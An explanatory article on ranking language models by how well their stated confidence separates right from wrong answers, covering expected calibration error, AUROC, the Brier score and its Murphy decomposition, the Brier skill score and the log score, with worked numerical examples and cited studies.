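# Separating discrimination from calibration when ranking language models on accuracy

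## What an accuracy score measures and what it leaves out

A language model is a program that answers questions by producing text one short piece, or token, at a time. Developers and outside testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and leaderboards rank the models by accuracy, the share of all the questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy is easy to compute and understand, but it treats all correct answers alike and everything else alike, so it doesn't show how sure the model was, or whether it sounded just as sure when it was wrong. Weather forecasters faced the same problem decades before language models existed, and most of the tools they built for it work for language models with little change.

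Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right, so they tie on an accuracy leaderboard. The first model gives half its answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of those 50 are right. It gives the other half with 30% confidence, and 15 of those are right. The second model gives every answer with 95% confidence. An office with time to check only 50 answers from each model could check the first model's low-confidence half and find 35 of its 40 errors. The second model's confidence scores don't help the office choose which answers to check, and 50 picked at random would contain about 20 errors.

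Two real models can have nearly the same accuracy but very different stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LifeEval, in which a model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability, and even a perfect guesser would average only 56.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% with an average stated confidence of 53.4%, while Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% with an average stated confidence of 79.8%. Haiku's overconfidence also grew almost one for one with the difficulty of the question. Since Haiku scored close to the ceiling, its stated confidence must have hardly changed as its chance of success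 fell. LifeEval is a lenient test of whether a model can express doubt, because the difficulty is visible in the question itself (a guess is clearly less likely to fall within one year of the truth than within twenty).

### Five quantities that move separately

A model abstains when it declines to answer a question, for example by saying "I don't know". From here on, accuracy counts an abstention as not correct. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10 has an accuracy of 60%, not 67%, and an abstention rate of 10%.

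A model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1, read as its probability that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 answers at 80% confidence, about 160 of them should be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. A group with 80% average confidence and 65% accuracy has a gap of 0.15. Comparing average confidence with accuracy across all the answers at once could hide miscalibration, because overconfidence on hard questions can cancel underconfidence on easy ones.

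Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that the AUROC does not depend on calibration, since it uses only the order of the confidence values.

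A little arithmetic shows how freely these move. Each row below describes a model that answers all of 100 questions.

| Confidence stated | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half (45 right), 30% on half (15 right) | 60% | 0 | 0.81 |
| 95% on everything | 60% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 60% on everything | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% on half (45 right), 80% on half (15 right) | 60% | 0.295 | 0.81 |
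| 70% on half (35 right), 10% on half (5 right) | 40% | 0 | 0.81 |

The model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels don't help a user decide which answers to check. The model that assigns 99% and 80% ranks its answers exactly as well as the one that assigns 90% and 30%, though its confidence levels are much too high. The model in the last row gets a third fewer answers right than the others, but its calibration and discrimination are as good as the best of them.

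Accuracy also gives a model no credit for abstaining instead of answering wrongly. A model that gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong ties with one that gets 60 right and says "I don't know" to the other 40. Abstaining can even lower the score. If the model in the first row declines the half of the questions it is least sure about, it avoids 35 errors but loses 15 correct answers, so its accuracy drops from 60% to 45%.

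### Where the confidence number comes from

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model usually answers without giving a probability, so a researcher who wants a confidence number has to extract one. The four common ways of doing this measure slightly different things.

At each step a model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability it gives to its own answer can serve as its confidence. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on such questions, provided the prompt listed the lettered options before the model chose. Accuracy and calibration both fell when they replaced one option with "none of the above".

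Confidence is harder to measure from token probabilities when a model answers in free text, because the model splits its probability among all the phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that post-training (the stages that follow the first training on raw text) often skews token probabilities, and that nobody can sum over every string that would count as correct. As one workaround, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't get low confidence scores merely because they are long.

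Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which turns the problem back into multiple choice. After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is used as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, more on short answers than on long ones.

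Researchers compute P(True) in different ways. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", whereas *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of the "true" option without normalizing it. The two methods agree only when the model puts nearly all its probability on those two replies.

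The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* does this with a follow-up message that requests only the probability that the guess is correct. The temperature is set to 0, so the model always picks its most probable token. The researchers discard any reply without a usable number. Others ask for a hedge in ordinary words and convert it to a number afterwards. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares these hedges with percentages, token probabilities and repeated samples on 1,000 questions in each language.

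Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires no special access, but the percentage can carry almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked plainly for a percentage, report close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct. Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model is told it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's, and finds that models are overconfident when it is presented as their own.

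The last method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight samples in ten name the same city, the confidence is 0.8. This needs only the model's text output, but it multiplies the computation, and someone must decide which differently worded answers are equivalent. The number of samples varies. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses 4 by default and 32 on AIME, a mathematics competition. It also combines this method with stated confidence by averaging the percentages given in the samples that agree with the majority.

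Agreement among a model's samples is also an imperfect measure of whether its answers are right. A model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it every time. Samples can also disagree when most of them are right. Kadavath and colleagues cite an example from the researcher Owain Evans in which a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks integers at random, it will be right about three times in four, but its samples will almost never agree.

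How many of these methods a tester can use depends on what the developer exposes. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and read every token probability. Closed models expose much less. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Google returned log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) for only the 20 most likely tokens, that OpenAI had stopped returning any for its GPT-5 models, and that Anthropic had never offered them. Access has not improved since. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request log probabilities when the model's reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude models with OpenAI's software, lists the log probability field as always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's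 developer forum found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash still did, though this is one person's report.

Token probabilities are therefore unavailable for most of the leading closed models, and so is P(True) in its original form. Evaluators can still get a rougher P(True) by asking the model the true-or-false question many times and taking the share of "true" replies. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) includes this variant among the 27 confidence methods it tests, 16 of which need access to a model's internals. Stated percentages and repeated samples are available for every model, but with fewer controls than the published procedures rely on. For instance, Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1, so evaluators can't ask them for a percentage at temperature 0.

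This matters because the methods can give different results. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer, its stated percentage and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. That probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Its average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of the stated percentage stayed at 0.70, so which method did better on average depended on the preceding text. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, the change in text caused a statistically significant reversal in which method had the higher AUROC.

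The five models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion. A calibration figure therefore depends on both the model and the measuring procedure, and two models' figures can be safely compared only when the procedure was the same for both.

### Brier's problem

A poorly chosen score for confidence can distort the forecasts it grades. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Whatever scale an office chose, its forecasters could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. They might then announce something other than what they expected. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and he looked for a grading scheme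 that would give them no reason to do it.

Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be graded by squared error. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09; if it stays dry, the penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

Hedging raises a forecaster's expected penalty under squared error. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and announces c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when c equals p and grows as c moves away from p. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 for announcing 70% and 0.30 for announcing certainty. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best in expectation by stating its true belief.

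Many reasonable-looking scores don't reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. One example is a score that penalises the unsquared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Under this score, the same forecaster, who believes the event is 70% likely, has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so will learn to exaggerate.

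Accuracy does not depend on a model's stated confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.7 of a point whether it states 70%, states 100% or says nothing about its confidence. Accuracy could be called proper in a weak sense, since reporting confidence honestly does not lower the expected score. It is not strictly proper like the Brier score, under which only honest reporting gives the best expected score. Accuracy therefore gives a model no reason to report doubt, and it rewards guessing because an abstention earns nothing.

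Brier's own example illustrates the difference with ten forecasts from a period when it rained three times out of ten. Someone who forecast "no rain" every time, with complete certainty, would have been right 70% of the time without being able to tell one occasion from another, and would have a Brier score of 0.30. Forecasting a 30% chance every time takes no more skill, but it matches how often it rained and gets a better score of 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by using only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". The figures he printed, 0.42 and 0.19, are double the modern ones because he counted each miss twice, once under rain and once under no rain.

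The meteorologist Allan Murphy took the even stronger view in 1993 that ignoring uncertainty generally produces "the largest possible reduction in quality and value". Brown quotes him in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, a survey of methods for grading rain forecasts.

Brier also printed a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, which shows discrimination without calibration. When the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When they put it at 80% or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their numbers were far too high. Brier advised them to adjust their scale, which is easy because anyone with a record of past forecasts can relabel "80% or more" as "about 50%". If the forecasters had given the same number every day, relabelling could not have separated the wetter occasions from the drier ones.

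### Knowing, and telling when one knows

Accuracy measures how often a model answers correctly, while discrimination measures how well its confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. People often conflate the two, partly because they improve together in many experiments. Kadavath and colleagues found that in almost all cases their models became better calibrated, and better at judging their own answers, as they grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. A reader could easily conclude that a more accurate model is also better at judging its own answers, and that a single ranking is enough for both.

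But in the same experiments, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task. They compared the two across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large benchmark with contributions from many research groups.

They also trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, it ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was a poor 0.19. After training on a mix of tasks that included arithmetic, its AUROC rose to 0.99 and its Brier score fell to 0.04. The extra training probably mostly corrected the scale of the predicted probabilities, as with Brier's rain forecasters. On a third task, predicting the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained classifier's Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have received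 for predicting 50% every time.

None of this settles whether accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse or models become less likely to say "I don't know", or whether this has already happened as developers train successive models to do well on benchmarks that mostly count right answers. Hu and colleagues want calibration metrics to become a standard part of benchmark reports, which would at least make the evidence available. However, a single Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions, so readers need to separate these parts before comparing two models.

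## How the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Suppose an older and a newer model answer the same 1,000 questions. The older model gives 80% confidence on 400 of them, with 320 right, and 30% on the other 600, with 180 right. The newer model gives 95% on 800, with 680 right, and 80% on the other 200, with 120 right. Accuracy rises from 50% to 80% and the Brier score improves from 0.190 to 0.166, but calibration gets worse. The older model's confidence matches its results exactly, whereas the newer model is overconfident at both levels. Someone who saw only the accuracy and Brier score would probably conclude that the newer model's confidence was more reliable too.

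The Brier score improved anyway because it also depends on how often the model is right, whatever confidence it states. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to separate this effect of accuracy from the rest of the score. His new method kept an equivalent measure of calibration to the one in his earlier method but changed the measure of resolution, and it became the standard.

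### Murphy's partition, step by step

To split the Brier score, we first group answers that have the same stated confidence. For group k, let cₖ be the stated confidence, aₖ the fraction of answers that are right, and wₖ the group's share of all answers. Let a be the model's overall accuracy.

Take a single group first. The algebra in Brier's argument against hedging also works for counted answers, with the success rate aₖ in place of the probability p, so the average penalty in group k is

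(cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ)

In the newer model's 95% group, each of the 680 right answers has a squared error of 0.0025 and each of the 120 wrong ones has a squared error of 0.9025, which averages 0.1375. The formula gives the same result, 0.10² + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1375. If the model had assigned 85% instead, the first term (0.01) would have been zero. The second term (0.1275) would be the same for any single probability assigned to the whole group, because the model didn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

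Next, average over the groups, weighting each by its size. The squared gaps between confidence and success rate average out to the calibration error. That leaves the average of aₖ(1 − aₖ), and some forecasters stop there, with a two-term version of the score. Murphy's version compares this remainder with a(1 − a), which is what it would be if all the answers were in one group. The weighted average of aₖ is a, and the weighted average of aₖ² exceeds a² by the variance of the success rates. So

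Σ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ) = a(1 − a) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)²

and the whole score is

Brier = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is calibration error, the second is resolution, and the third is uncertainty. Resolution has a minus sign because it is the only one of the three that improves the score as it grows.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter method, which computes the Brier score three times on the same answers. The first score uses the stated confidences, the second replaces each confidence with its group's actual success rate, and the third replaces every confidence with the overall accuracy. For the newer model, the scores are 0.166, 0.150 and 0.160. The calibration error is the first minus the second (0.016), resolution is the third minus the second (0.010), and uncertainty is the third (0.160). Siegert points out that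 the method doesn't depend on squared error, so it can split other scores too.

Murphy's formula is exact only if all the answers in a group have the same confidence. When testers group similar values, the formula's result may differ slightly from the Brier score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses ten groups of equal width, and the difference for stated percentages was between 0.003 and 0.006.

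### What each term rewards

The calibration error shrinks as stated confidence approaches the success rate in each group. Unlike the ECE, it squares the gaps between the two, so it puts more weight on large gaps. In the newer model, the 200 answers with a 20-point gap add 0.008 to the calibration error, as much as the 800 answers with a 10-point gap. The model's ECE is 0.12, and the larger group contributes twice as much to it as the smaller one.

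Stating the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer gives zero calibration error but no resolution. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) includes this strategy as a baseline, and the baseline's Brier score of 0.16 consists entirely of the uncertainty term. Something similar can happen by accident. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to rate their own answers on seven scales, including confidence, effort and how pleasant the task was. The pleasantness ratings had a low calibration error, which the researchers attributed to the ratings staying close to the mean. The confidence ratings had reasonable resolution but a much larger calibration error.

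Resolution grows as the groups' success rates move apart. It can't exceed the uncertainty term, and equals it only when each group's answers are either all right or all wrong. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much can be missed by measuring calibration alone. The researchers compared stated confidence with a signal taken from the model's internals and a consensus signal taken from its behaviour. They had predicted that the consensus signal would have the lowest ECE and stated confidence the highest. ECE was 0.037 for the internal signal, 0.043 for the consensus signal and 0.036 for stated confidence, too close to tell apart. Yet the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. These pooled figures covered different questions for each signal, which may account for part of the difference.

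A model can have high resolution even if its confidence numbers are badly calibrated. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a guide to grading weather forecasts, notes that forecasts can be wrong and still have resolution, as long as they sort the occasions into groups with different outcomes. For example, a model might get half its answers right but state 0% confidence in every right answer and 100% in every wrong one. Its resolution is 0.25, the highest possible at that accuracy. Its calibration error and Brier score are both 1, the worst possible. Anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the confidence numbers to tell exactly which answers are right.

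The uncertainty term, a(1 − a), doesn't depend on stated confidence. It peaks at 0.25 when half the outcomes go each way and falls to zero when they all go the same way. In weather forecasting, it measures how variable the weather was. The working group's example of a high-quality forecast with little value is clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, where the uncertainty term for rain would be close to zero.

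### The two models, term by term

For the older model, resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.060. For the newer one it is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.010.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.016 | +0.016 |
| Resolution | 0.060 | 0.010 | −0.050 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.250 | 0.160 | −0.090 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.190 | 0.166 | −0.024 |
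| Brier skill score (higher is better) | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.28 |

The changes in calibration and resolution worsened the Brier score by 0.066, but a larger fall in the uncertainty term improved it overall. That fall came entirely from the model answering more questions correctly, which the reported accuracy already showed. The better Brier score therefore added no information about the model's confidence, and it was misleading because calibration and resolution together had become worse.

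Most users should still prefer the newer model. Someone who can't check any answers gets 200 errors from it instead of 500. But the newer model's errors are harder to find, because it gave 95% confidence to 120 of its 200 errors, while the older model gave its lower confidence to 420 of its 500. A grading rule with a heavy enough penalty for errors could rank the older model first.

### The Brier skill score

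Forecasters have long known that a low Brier score may only mean that the weather was easy to predict. They correct for this by comparing the score with that of a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate on every occasion. The Brier skill score is

skill = 1 − Brier / uncertainty

which Murphy's partition turns into

skill = (resolution − calibration error) / uncertainty

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one that always predicts the base rate has a skill of 0. Skill is negative when the calibration error is larger than the resolution. The newer model's skill is 1 − 0.166/0.160, or about −0.04, so it would have had a better Brier score if it had stated 80% confidence in every answer. Relabelling its two confidence levels as 85% and 60% would remove the calibration error, but would raise its skill only to 0.06, a quarter of the older model's 0.24.

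The skill score becomes very sensitive to calibration errors as accuracy approaches 100%, because the uncertainty term in its denominator approaches zero. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a skill score of −0.82. A model that is right half the time and always states 41% is also off by nine points, but its skill score is −0.03. A very accurate model can therefore have a very low skill score because of a calibration error that few users would notice.

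Skill also depends on the reference forecast. Siegert argues that the long-run base rate is often a poor choice, and that forecasters should compare their forecasts with whatever people would otherwise use. His example is forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe, scored with an extension of the Brier score to continuous quantities. Because there was a warming trend, a reference based on the previous summer's temperature did better than the long-run distribution. With the stronger reference, the resolution of the same forecasts fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees, while the calibration error didn't change.

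The same problem arises when a benchmark mixes easy and hard subjects. Suppose a model gets 95% of 500 arithmetic questions right and 35% of 500 questions about obscure people. If it states 95% confidence on every arithmetic question and 35% on every biographical one, its skill is 0.40, although it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one within either subject. A user who already knew that the model was bad at biography would learn nothing from its confidence. The verification working group warns that pooling dissimilar cases can make forecasts look more skilful than they are, and recommends grading them in more uniform sets. For a language model, a stricter reference would be its accuracy in each subject.

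### Resolution and the narrower meaning of discrimination

Resolution is one measure of discrimination in the broad sense used so far, but meteorologists often use "discrimination" more narrowly. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, started from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, meaning how often each forecast occurs together with each outcome. They described two ways to factor it, one based on the distribution of outcomes given each forecast and the other on the distribution of forecasts given each outcome. In a table of definitions adapted from Murphy and Winkler's later work, Brown places resolution under the first approach and discrimination under the second.

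For a language model, resolution concerns, for example, how many of the answers given at 95% confidence were right, while discrimination in the narrow sense concerns how much confidence the model stated when it was wrong. Brown measures discrimination as the difference between the average forecast when the event happened and the average when it didn't. In her example, two forecasters predicted whether aircraft would meet icing conditions near large American cities. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead averaged 59% when icing occurred and 45% when it didn't. Their forecasts for 1 to 8 hours ahead averaged 66% and 37%, so the shorter-range forecasts discriminated about twice as well.

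In the two-model example, the older model's average confidence is 62% when it is right and 38% when it is wrong. The newer model's averages are 93% and 89%. The AUROC, which also compares right answers with wrong ones, falls from 0.74 to 0.63. The gap between the averages and the AUROC both favour the older model, as resolution does. But the three measures don't always move together, since relabelling the newer model's confidence levels as 85% and 60% widens its gap from about 4 points to 6 without changing its resolution or AUROC.

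Looking at right and wrong answers separately also shows more clearly how accuracy affects the Brier score. The older model's average penalty is 0.20 on its right answers and 0.18 on its wrong ones, while the newer model's averages are 0.01 and 0.80. The newer model's errors are far more overconfident, but they are only a fifth of its answers, so most of the weight falls on the 0.01. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that, within a family of measures related to the Brier score, only those that depend solely on these two averages are unaffected by changes in the mix of positive and negative cases (here, right and wrong answers). The ordinary Brier score is affected because it weights the averages by the number of right and wrong answers.

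### The same questions, but different events

Two forecasters who predict rain in the same city over the same month have equal uncertainty terms, because it rains on the same days for both, so the term cancels out when their scores are compared. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe the term as a property of the forecasting environment, not the forecaster. Their data come from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Four forecasting systems each predicted the outcomes of the same 76 questions. The uncertainty term was 0.769 for all four, so their ranking depended only on calibration and discrimination. The system with the best discrimination, at 0.607, had the worst overall score because its calibration error was the largest.

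The uncertainty term depends on the model as well as the test. If the event is "my answer is right", its base rate is the model's own accuracy, which on the same questions is 50% for the older model and 80% for the newer one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore warns that the term is comparable only within one combination of model and dataset. Comparing several confidence methods on one model's answers is safe because the answers and their base rate stay fixed, but the base rate can change when a tester compares different models.

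The uncertainty term, a(1 − a), peaks at 50% accuracy, so greater accuracy can raise or lower the Brier score. It raises the uncertainty term below 50% and lowers it above 50%, as in the two-model example. On the harder tasks of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B answered 26.6% correctly and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash 52.4%, which gives uncertainty terms of 0.195 and 0.249. If each model had stated its overall accuracy on those tasks as its confidence in every answer, Gemini would have had the worse Brier score despite getting about twice as many answers right.

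Merkle and Hartman also note that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, one can't beat the other on both calibration and discrimination. This holds when they share the same uncertainty term, but it can fail for language models judged on their own answers, because the models may differ in accuracy. Suppose one model is right 84% of the time and always states 100% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.16. A second model states 80% confidence on half the questions and 20% on the other half, and is perfectly calibrated at both levels. It is right on half the questions overall and also has a Brier score of 0.16, but it is better than the first model on both calibration and resolution.

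A model that answers "banana" to every question and states 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score of zero, because it is always wrong and always predicts that it will be. All three terms are zero, and the skill score is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. If the model is right once in a hundred questions and always states 1%, its Brier score is 0.0099 and its skill score is exactly 0. A model that is right 99 times in a hundred and always states 99% has the same two scores, so neither score can replace accuracy.

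The Brier score is a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence, but it doesn't reward choosing the best answer. Suppose a model thinks four options have chances of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If it picks the first and honestly states 60%, its expected penalty is 0.24. If it picks one of the least likely options and honestly states 10%, its expected penalty is 0.09. A weather forecaster can't get a better score this way, because they can't affect whether it rains.

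*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests language models on four-option questions, shows that the problem extends beyond contrived models. It asks each model for one answer and the probability that the answer is right, then computes a Brier score and describes lower scores as better calibration. Its baseline, random guessing with a stated probability of 25%, has an expected score of 0.1875. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is equally well calibrated and twice as accurate, but its score is worse, at 0.25.

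The benchmark treats a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, which has an expected penalty of 0.1875. The developers chose this because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that decline the hardest questions. But an answer whose stated confidence p matches its chance of being right has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is above 0.1875 for any p between 25% and 75%. A model would therefore have a better expected score if it refused than if it gave such an answer at 60% confidence.

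### Scoring the answer options instead

A tester can avoid unequal base rates by asking for a probability on every option, rather than only the probability that the chosen answer is right. Brier's original score used probabilities for both "rain" and "no rain", and it extends to any number of options. The penalty for a question is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

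The events are now statements such as "the correct option is A" and "the correct option is B", and their outcomes are the same for every model. With four options and an answer key that uses each letter equally often, the uncertainty term is always 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75. A model can no longer improve its score by picking an answer it can identify as wrong, because its probabilities must add up to 100% across the options. If it puts nothing on one wrong option and a third on each of the others, its penalty is 0.67, slightly better than the 0.75 for spreading its probability evenly. The lower penalty is appropriate because ruling out a wrong option takes some knowledge.

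The two-model example looks very different when scored this way. Suppose all 1,000 questions have four options, and each model spreads its leftover probability evenly over the three it didn't choose. Suppose also that when a model is wrong, each of those three is equally likely to be correct.

| Scored on all four options | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.021 |
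| Resolution | 0.163 | 0.417 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.587 | 0.355 |
| Brier skill score (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Calibration gets worse under both methods, but resolution falls when the event is "my answer is right" and rises steeply when the events are the options themselves, because the baselines differ. Under the first method, resolution measures how far each group's success rate is from the model's own accuracy. The newer model's groups succeed 85% and 60% of the time, not far from its average of 80%. Under the second, resolution measures how far those rates are from the 25% that guessing would achieve, and both are well above it. Resolution under the second method therefore includes knowledge of the subject as well as the ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

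An experiment with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, shows that resolution reflects what a model knows. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for correcting a classifier's probabilities that earlier researchers had judged the best on calibration error. Averaged over seven classifiers on a ten-class set of images, the method cut calibration error from 0.063 to 0.009, but it also cut resolution from 8.28 to 7.18 (all these scores are multiplied by 100). The uncertainty term stayed the same, so the loss of resolution raised the Brier score from 0.78 to 1.83. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0% on this set, and from 77.5% to 48.3% on a set with a hundred classes.

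When models are scored on the same answer options, a model can get high resolution just by knowing a lot, so high resolution doesn't show that it knows when it is likely to be wrong. Scoring each model on whether its own answer is right isolates that ability better, but the base rates then differ between models. A tester who wants to know whether accuracy and self-assessment diverge therefore needs the separate terms of the Brier score for the models' own answers. The tester can compare overall scores fairly by using the shared answer options.

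Option scoring needs the same list of possible outcomes for every model. Multiple-choice tests and true-or-false statements have such a list, as do forecasting questions, whose outcomes don't depend on what any model says. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) scores language models on events from prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen. To compare two models, it subtracts one model's penalty from the other's on each market and averages the differences, which keeps variation in question difficulty from obscuring the result. It uses only markets where both models gave a usable forecast, because forecasts aren't missing at random and every way of filling them in would bias the comparison. Without that restriction, the two models could again have different base rates.

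Option labels are arbitrary, so the base rate of "A" reflects only how the test's writers ordered the answers. Merkle and Hartman therefore shuffle each question's options many times and average the terms over the shuffles. They acknowledge that the resulting base rate is artificial, but it is the same for every forecaster.

The tester must also get a probability for every option. Without token probabilities, the tester has to ask the model for a percentage for each option, and these may not add up to 100. Questions with free-text answers don't come with a list of options, so one model may answer "1912" and another "1915", and each states the probability of a different event. A tester could write a list of candidate answers and have every model rate them all, but recognising a correct answer on a list is a different task from producing one.

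## The log score, and estimating the terms from real test results

Like the Brier score, the log score is a proper scoring rule that splits into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, which is −ln c for a right answer at confidence c and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, the penalty is 0.22 for a right answer and 1.61 for a wrong one. These scores are in nats because they use natural logarithms. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms, which give scores in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

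### How the log score splits

The split replaces squared gaps with two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable an event is. For an event that happens with frequency a, it is

H(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

which is zero when the outcome never varies and peaks at 0.693 when a is 50%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the extra penalty, on average, for stating c when the true frequency is a:

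KL(a‖c) = a ln(a/c) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − c))

The divergence is zero only when c equals a. Unlike the squared gap, it changes if the stated and true values are swapped. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and its true accuracy is 50%, the divergence is 0.51. Swapping those values gives 0.37, while the squared gap is 0.16 in both cases.

In Murphy's partition, the average Brier penalty in group k is (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). The average log penalty in the same group is KL(aₖ‖cₖ) + H(aₖ). Averaging over the groups, and comparing their entropies with the entropy of the overall accuracy, gives

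Log score = Σ wₖ KL(aₖ‖cₖ) − Σ wₖ KL(aₖ‖a) + H(a)

The terms are again calibration error, resolution and uncertainty, in that order.

Bröcker (2008) showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper scoring rule splits this way, for any finite number of outcomes. Each rule has its own entropy, the expected penalty for stating the true probability, and its own divergence, the extra expected penalty for stating any other probability. For the Brier score, these are a(1 − a) and the squared gap. Bröcker credits DeGroot and Fienberg with a similar 1982 result for two-outcome events, which few atmospheric scientists seemed to know.

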